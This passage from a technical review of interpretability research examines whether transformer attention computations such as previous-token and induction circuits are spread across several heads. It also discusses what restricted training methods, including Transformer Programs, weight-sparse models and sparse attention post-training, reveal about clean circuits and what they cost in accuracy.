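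Removing subcomponents doesn't show whether the heads divide one large job or do unrelated jobs, because the result would be the same in both cases. The low overlap between what the heads read doesn't show this either, since five heads that divide one large job would read different subspaces, but five unrelated heads might too.

Three further tests would be more informative:

- **Separate strengths for each head's slice.** If some texts need only head 1's slice and others only head 2's, the subcomponent combines two jobs.
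- **A later component that needs both heads.** If some later computation fails without either head's contribution, the heads produce something together that neither produces alone.
- **A trained model with independent heads that read the same signal.** If the method merges them anyway, spanning several heads is weak evidence of a shared computation.

The paper comes closest to tracing how the model later uses previous-token behaviour in its princess example. The last attention layer carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost", through query and key subcomponents that are almost always active. Removing one output subcomponent changes the model's top prediction from "her" to "his". This shows a purpose for previous-token behaviour, but the analysis follows subcomponents rather than heads, so it doesn't show whether carrying the information takes more than one head.

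It is also uncertain whether a new run would produce the same subcomponents. Across runs with different random seeds, the best matches for the read and write directions had average cosine similarities of 0.52 and 0.48, compared with about 0.13 for untrained ones. The average for whole rank-one pieces was 0.28, while transcoders trained on one layer at a time reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a subcomponent that spans several heads in one run might be divided differently in another. These averages cover many subcomponents and don't show whether the previous-token pair recurs.

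### Punctuation at different distances

Another of the paper's examples is closer to the made-up pair of heads. In it, the same query subcomponent, which is almost always active, interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". This key subcomponent matters at 16% of tokens, and the interaction is generally strongest further back in the text.

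The heads attend over different distances. Head 4 attends to boundary tokens many places back, heads 0 and 5 to those only a few places back, and head 2 weakly to very recent ones. Head 1 seems mainly to make boundary tokens attend more to themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as a distributed search for boundaries at short and long range. It could equally be several heads that detect punctuation for different purposes and happen to use the same signals.

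The heads move related information. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the associated value subcomponents have automatically generated labels for things such as commas and semicolons, opening brackets and quotation marks, and line breaks with indentation. The heads again read from fairly different subspaces, though they write to somewhat more similar ones than random heads would. This information could help the model close a bracket, continue a bulleted list or keep track of a quotation. The researchers note that they would have to follow it into later layers to find out how the model uses it, and a single purpose there would be the best reason to count the heads as one computation.

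### Tests on a known induction circuit

Parameter decomposition is easier to test on a model whose circuit is known. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied an earlier version of the method to a toy transformer whose task requires both steps of the induction circuit, and counted only errors on the last token. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the decomposition identified the induction heads.

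This is a useful check that the method can find real attention steps, but it doesn't address the merging of heads. The method couldn't have merged the two steps, because they are in different layers and each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix.

If a start token replaced the correction for position 1, a correct decomposition of the four-token circuit would split its induction head into 16 subcomponents: four token-matching query subcomponents, four key, four value and four output, with one of each kind per token. After A B C A, the query subcomponent for "current token is A" matters at the last position, and the key subcomponent for "previous token is A" matters at the second. The method finds the subcomponents, but someone still has to put them together.

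Bushnaq and colleagues use a procedure that groups subcomponents only if they matter at the same position. They give the query and key sides of an induction head as an example of what it can miss. The procedure can therefore join several heads within one matrix but fail to join the two sides of a single head.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* also applied the method to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. It warns that when a decomposition covers only a small part of what a model does, training can write new computation into the unused components, possibly producing a smaller circuit than the original model's. If such a decomposition spread a behaviour over several heads, that would be poor evidence that GPT-2 itself does.

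*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses a different method to examine one head known as a previous-token head. When this head attends from "went" to the preceding "John", much of the attention score comes from two dense components, which are active on most tokens, and from components for names and for words that follow names. Removing these components suppresses the previous-token pattern. Here too, apparently simple attention to the preceding token relies partly on components that are nearly always active, and partly on a rule about content that the hand-designed head doesn't have. The example covers one pair of tokens in one head, so it offers no evidence about sharing between heads.

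The same paper tests for induction with random tokens that repeat in the same order, and for duplicate detection with random tokens that repeat in a shuffled order. A component that only detects repeated tokens should respond to both tests, whereas an induction component needs the order to repeat as well. In a duplicate-token head, a value component for "John" and an output component for "duplicate name" had a strong causal effect on each other. One head can therefore carry out this step in a recognisable form, so a cross-head explanation would have to improve on the single-head one.

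### What would count as a confirmed case?

Luger and colleagues ask for more than a piece of the weights that acts in several heads. They describe two findings that they would be excited to see:

- **A behaviour that is visible only in a group.** It is hard to interpret in any one head, but becomes clear when one looks at a few heads that attend between the same tokens.
- **A feature hidden in weak activity.** It appears in the low activations of many heads, each of which seems to have a different, interpretable job when it is strongly active.

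The second kind has a precedent in MLP layers, where earlier work found a feature for Hebrew text that was hard to see in individual neurons. In attention, weak contributions from several heads would have to add up to something useful, even though each head's strongest examples suggested a different behaviour.

They rule out a known group of heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that help decide where to break lines, because each head is interpretable on its own, even though together they carry out a complex behaviour. By the same reasoning, a circuit with one previous-token head and one induction head wouldn't qualify, nor would a group of heads that each copy a different, recognisable part of the same token's information.

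The previous-token result fares differently under each standard:

| Standard | What it requires | Previous-token result |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed computation, as Bushnaq and colleagues use the term | An interpretable computation that acts in several heads | Supported, if the heads form one computation |
| Attention superposition, as Bushnaq and colleagues define it | More computations than the heads that carry them | Not shown |
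| Visible only in a group | Individual heads that are hard to interpret | Not met, because head 1 is recognisable on its own |
| Hidden in weak activity | Weak contributions from many heads that matter together | Not tested |

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid calling their result attention superposition, because a computation can be distributed without meeting that definition. Counting the subcomponents can't show whether it is superposition. The second layer has 15 query subcomponents for six heads, but a single head of size 128 can hold several query directions without overlap.

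The previous-token result could most plausibly meet the fourth standard. Several heads attend to the preceding token more weakly than head 1, and they may have other, clearer functions. To meet the standard, someone would have to show that these weak contributions carry information that head 1 doesn't, that the model uses this information, and that it becomes interpretable only when the contributions are added up. The low overlap in what the heads read is consistent with these claims but doesn't establish any of them.

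Both of Luger and colleagues' standards depend on what a person can interpret. A head that seems obscure today might become clear with a better tool, and a behaviour would then no longer count as "visible only in a group", even though the model had not changed. The definition based on counting computations avoids this problem but needs an agreed way to count them. A convincing example would ideally satisfy both kinds of standard.

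The lack of a confirmed case is also only weak evidence that none exists. HeadVis mostly shows one head at a time, which suits behaviour that one head can explain. The internal version can also rank every head by its attention between two chosen tokens, which would be a natural way to look for a group of heads, but the public release can't.

Luger and colleagues want to find a real example before building a toy model that reproduces it, because they aren't sure existing toy models, including Anthropic's, capture anything that happens in real heads.

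## Can transformers be trained to have clean circuits, and at what cost?

Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so a transformer may learn a tangled circuit either because the task requires one or because nothing in training favoured a cleaner one. To tell which, researchers can restrict a transformer during training in a way that favours clean circuits, then measure how much accuracy it loses. If accuracy drops only slightly, the task doesn't require a tangled circuit.

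### Training a transformer to be a program

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) built many of Tracr's assumptions into the model, including a separate orthogonal subspace for every variable, and let training determine the rest. In the basic version, each head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values. Its QK circuit is a table that pairs each query value with exactly one key value, and the head attends to the closest token with the matching key value. After training, a fixed procedure converts the model into an equivalent Python program.

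These choices are all-or-nothing, but gradient descent needs gradual changes. Training therefore starts with mixtures, so a head may read partly from the token and partly from the position. Lowering a setting called the temperature then sharpens the mixtures until each becomes a single choice.

On a small induction task with letters and numbers, a two-layer model with one head per layer learned the hand-designed circuit and made no errors on held-out texts. The learned previous-token rule deviates only at position 9, which attends to position 0 instead of position 8. This causes no errors because position 9 can hold only the final letter, and the second head needs labels only on the numbers.

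Friedman and colleagues also tried seven algorithmic tasks with short inputs. Their best programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of them, but the heads, though readable, didn't together implement the algorithm a person would write. The hand-written RASP program for sorting needs two layers and one head, while the best learned one used three layers and eight heads. In a smaller sorting program, one head attends to a 1 near the start of the answer and to a 4 further on, then raises the score of the digit it finds. The program sorts the list by combining many such rules of thumb. A model can therefore spread a computation over many heads even when each head follows one simple rule and the variables are perfectly orthogonal.

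Standard transformers were more accurate than Transformer Programs on most of the tasks, by over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, because for many tasks they could write by hand a perfect program that training failed to find.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) shows how much the sharpening step can reduce accuracy. Partway through training, while its choices were still soft, a model for adding numbers got 90.5% of complete answers right. The program extracted from that checkpoint got 14.2% right, and after further training towards sharp choices, accuracy was 56.1%. Another task was to count, for each token in a list, how many distinct tokens occur equally often. All five training runs exceeded 99.8% accuracy with soft choices, but only one produced a final program with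 100% accuracy.

That one success shows the restricted model could represent a solution to the counting task, so the other four runs lost accuracy because of how they were trained. For addition, the restrictions may be part of the problem. The program Lee and colleagues wrote by hand needs $n+2$ layers for numbers of up to $n$ digits, although they don't claim this is the minimum.

A program can also be hard to understand as a whole even when each part is readable. Two programs that rank tokens by frequency each had 96 attention and MLP components and over 2,000 lines of Python. Lee and colleagues could explain particular wrong answers but not recover the full algorithm.

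### Keeping only a few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the number of nonzero weights instead of their form. At OpenAI, they trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also limited the activations, typically to one nonzero value in four.

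The effect of such a limit is easy to calculate for the four-token induction head. Each match needs one nonzero entry in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, and each copied token needs one in the value matrix and one in the output matrix. The table leaves out the start token.

| Arrangement | Query and key weights | Value and output weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 8 | 8 | 16 |
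| Two heads match everything, each writes half of every answer | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Two heads match everything, one copies A and B, the other C and D | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| One head matches A and B, the other C and D, both copy everything | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Like weight decay, the limit on nonzero weights favours a single induction head but doesn't discourage polysemantic heads. It discourages heads that each write half of the answer more than weight decay does, because a weight of one half counts as much toward the limit as a weight of one. It also favours storing each variable along its own coordinate axis, since most rotations would make zero weights nonzero.

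Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could perform it with all other parts frozen at their average activation. These parts are much smaller than heads and include single neurons and single query, key or value channels (one dimension of a head). The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect its parts.

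In a comparison of a sparse model and a dense one that predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given level of task performance.

The circuit for closing strings has only 12 parts and 9 weights. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One, $d$, detects a mark of either kind, and the other, $t$, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses $d$ as its key and $t$ as its value. Leaving out constant factors, it computes

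$$s_{ij} = q\,d_j, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, t_j.$$

The query $q$ is positive and nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark wherever the string ends. The sign of $h_i$ then determines which mark the model predicts. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in this circuit.

Another circuit tracks the types of variables. If a program contains `current = set()`, one head copies the name "current" onto the `set()` token. When the name appears again, a head in a later layer matches it against that copy and retrieves the type. This is K-composition, as in the induction circuit, but it uses four query-key channels and three value channels. Gao and colleagues call such circuits only partially interpretable.

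Even these models had some redundancy. To tell nested lists from flat ones, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text, and a head two layers later checks whether the average is high enough. In the layer between them, one head does essentially the same averaging and another copies the first head's result. Gao and colleagues left this layer out of their description and scaled up the first head's output to compensate. In the more complex circuits, they also found concepts "smeared" over several parts that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models.

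### What the sparse models cost

For a model of fixed total size, a tighter limit on nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gives smaller circuits and better predictions. This fits the idea that untangling features in superposition takes a wider model. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

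Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this gap comes from hardware, so it doesn't measure how much harder a clean computation is. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but gain little from zeros scattered through a matrix. The training method also leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Better methods and hardware could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect models with scattered zeros to ever be as efficient as dense ones.

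### Do the small circuits describe the sparse models?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results on language tasks such as matching a pronoun to a name. It also gave four lines of evidence that searching for small circuits can produce ones that don't reflect the model's true computation.

Like the pruning used to extract programs, such a search could hide a redundant head. It accepts a circuit once the average loss falls to 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the correct token. In the four-token circuit, when two heads each write half of the answer, either one alone still gives the correct token a probability of 0.98, so the search would discard the other and return a clean, single-head circuit.

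Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, and deleting a circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance. This is good evidence that the model depends on the circuit, but the test wouldn't reveal a spare head. For example, deleting the string-closing circuit removes the neurons that detect quotation marks, so a second head that read the same neurons would fail too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing parts at their average is weaker than a full test of whether a circuit is faithful.

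Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did not choose tasks in advance. They sampled individual weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters. Then, on text not used to write the rule, they deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and checked whether the original performance returned.

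| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model with the same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the surviving weights still have no reliable short description. The sample came only from MLP layers, so it can't show whether attention heads improve as much.

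A circuit found on one kind of prompt may also cover only part of how a model does a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined one dense model and two weight-sparse ones and found that, in all three, circuits for different prompt templates had little in common.

### Removing connections between tokens

A much cheaper approach starts with a trained model and removes most of the connections its heads make between tokens. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave each possible connection a gate $G_{ij}$ that is either open (1) or closed (0):

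$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad P(G_{ij}=1) = \sigma(q_i^\top k_j).$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key, and $\sigma$ turns their product into a probability. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near a chosen target. This method changes the original model's heads, unlike the wider gated blocks designed to imitate a layer.

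| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections remaining | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. The increases correspond to about 2% and 4% in perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model's predictions are. The true increases could be slightly larger, since more training might also have improved the original models. In a preliminary test, Draye and colleagues trained dense and sparse versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data. The two versions had comparable losses and retrieved information from long texts equally well, although the sparse one used only about 0.4% of its connections.

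In GPT-2, each head averages far fewer than one connection per token, so a head usually attends to no tokens, and the first token is unnecessary as a fallback. Attention to the first token almost disappears in the later layers.

Fewer connections also meant fewer heads per task. In one test, GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters. Reproducing 90% of its preference for the correct letter took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Each of the nine attended to a single token a fixed distance back. Induction heads would produce this pattern, but so would heads that count positions, because the repeated letters in this prompt are always the same distance apart. Across the other tasks tested in GPT-2 and OLMo, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

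These circuits are simpler, but they don't have one head per step. When the sparse GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in late layers carry information in parallel from "large" to the final position. These five heads account for 80% of the measured effect, while it takes more than 40 heads to reach that share in the original model. The penalty discourages duplicate heads, because every extra head that reads a token adds a connection. It doesn't discourage a head from doing several unrelated jobs, because three connections add the same penalty whether they are in one head or spread across three.

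### From restricted models to ordinary ones

GPT-2 and OLMo can make nearly the same predictions with far fewer attention connections, so much of the complexity in their original attention patterns isn't needed for the task. It remained because nothing in ordinary training pushed the models to remove it. We can't yet conclude the same about weights, because the sparse models are small and need a lot of compute, and their circuits are still partly tangled.

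The simpler circuit may not have been present in the original model. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads before and after their training on two tasks, and only about 40–50% were the same. Individual connections overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% when heads were matched at random. They conclude that the model reorganised its computation, as they had intended, rather than merely dropping the unimportant parts. Researchers can therefore use the sparse version to form hypotheses about how the original GPT-2 works, but they have to test them on the original.

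Gao and colleagues tried to make this link directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the pair to reproduce the dense model's predictions even when the computation started in one model and finished in the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

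This is causal evidence that the two models represent the type of quotation mark in related ways. It doesn't show how many heads the dense model uses to move that information, because the bridges connect only the residual streams, where the heads' outputs are already added together.

The sparse model's bracket-counting circuit averages over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. Both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this error. The dense models may therefore average over brackets too, but we can't tell from this error whether one head or many do the averaging.

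A more direct test would be to take a sparse model, remove the sparsity restriction and continue with ordinary training. If its circuits stayed small, that would show that ordinary training can at least preserve a clean solution. If they spread over more heads without improving the predictions, that would be strong evidence that training itself favours distributed circuits.
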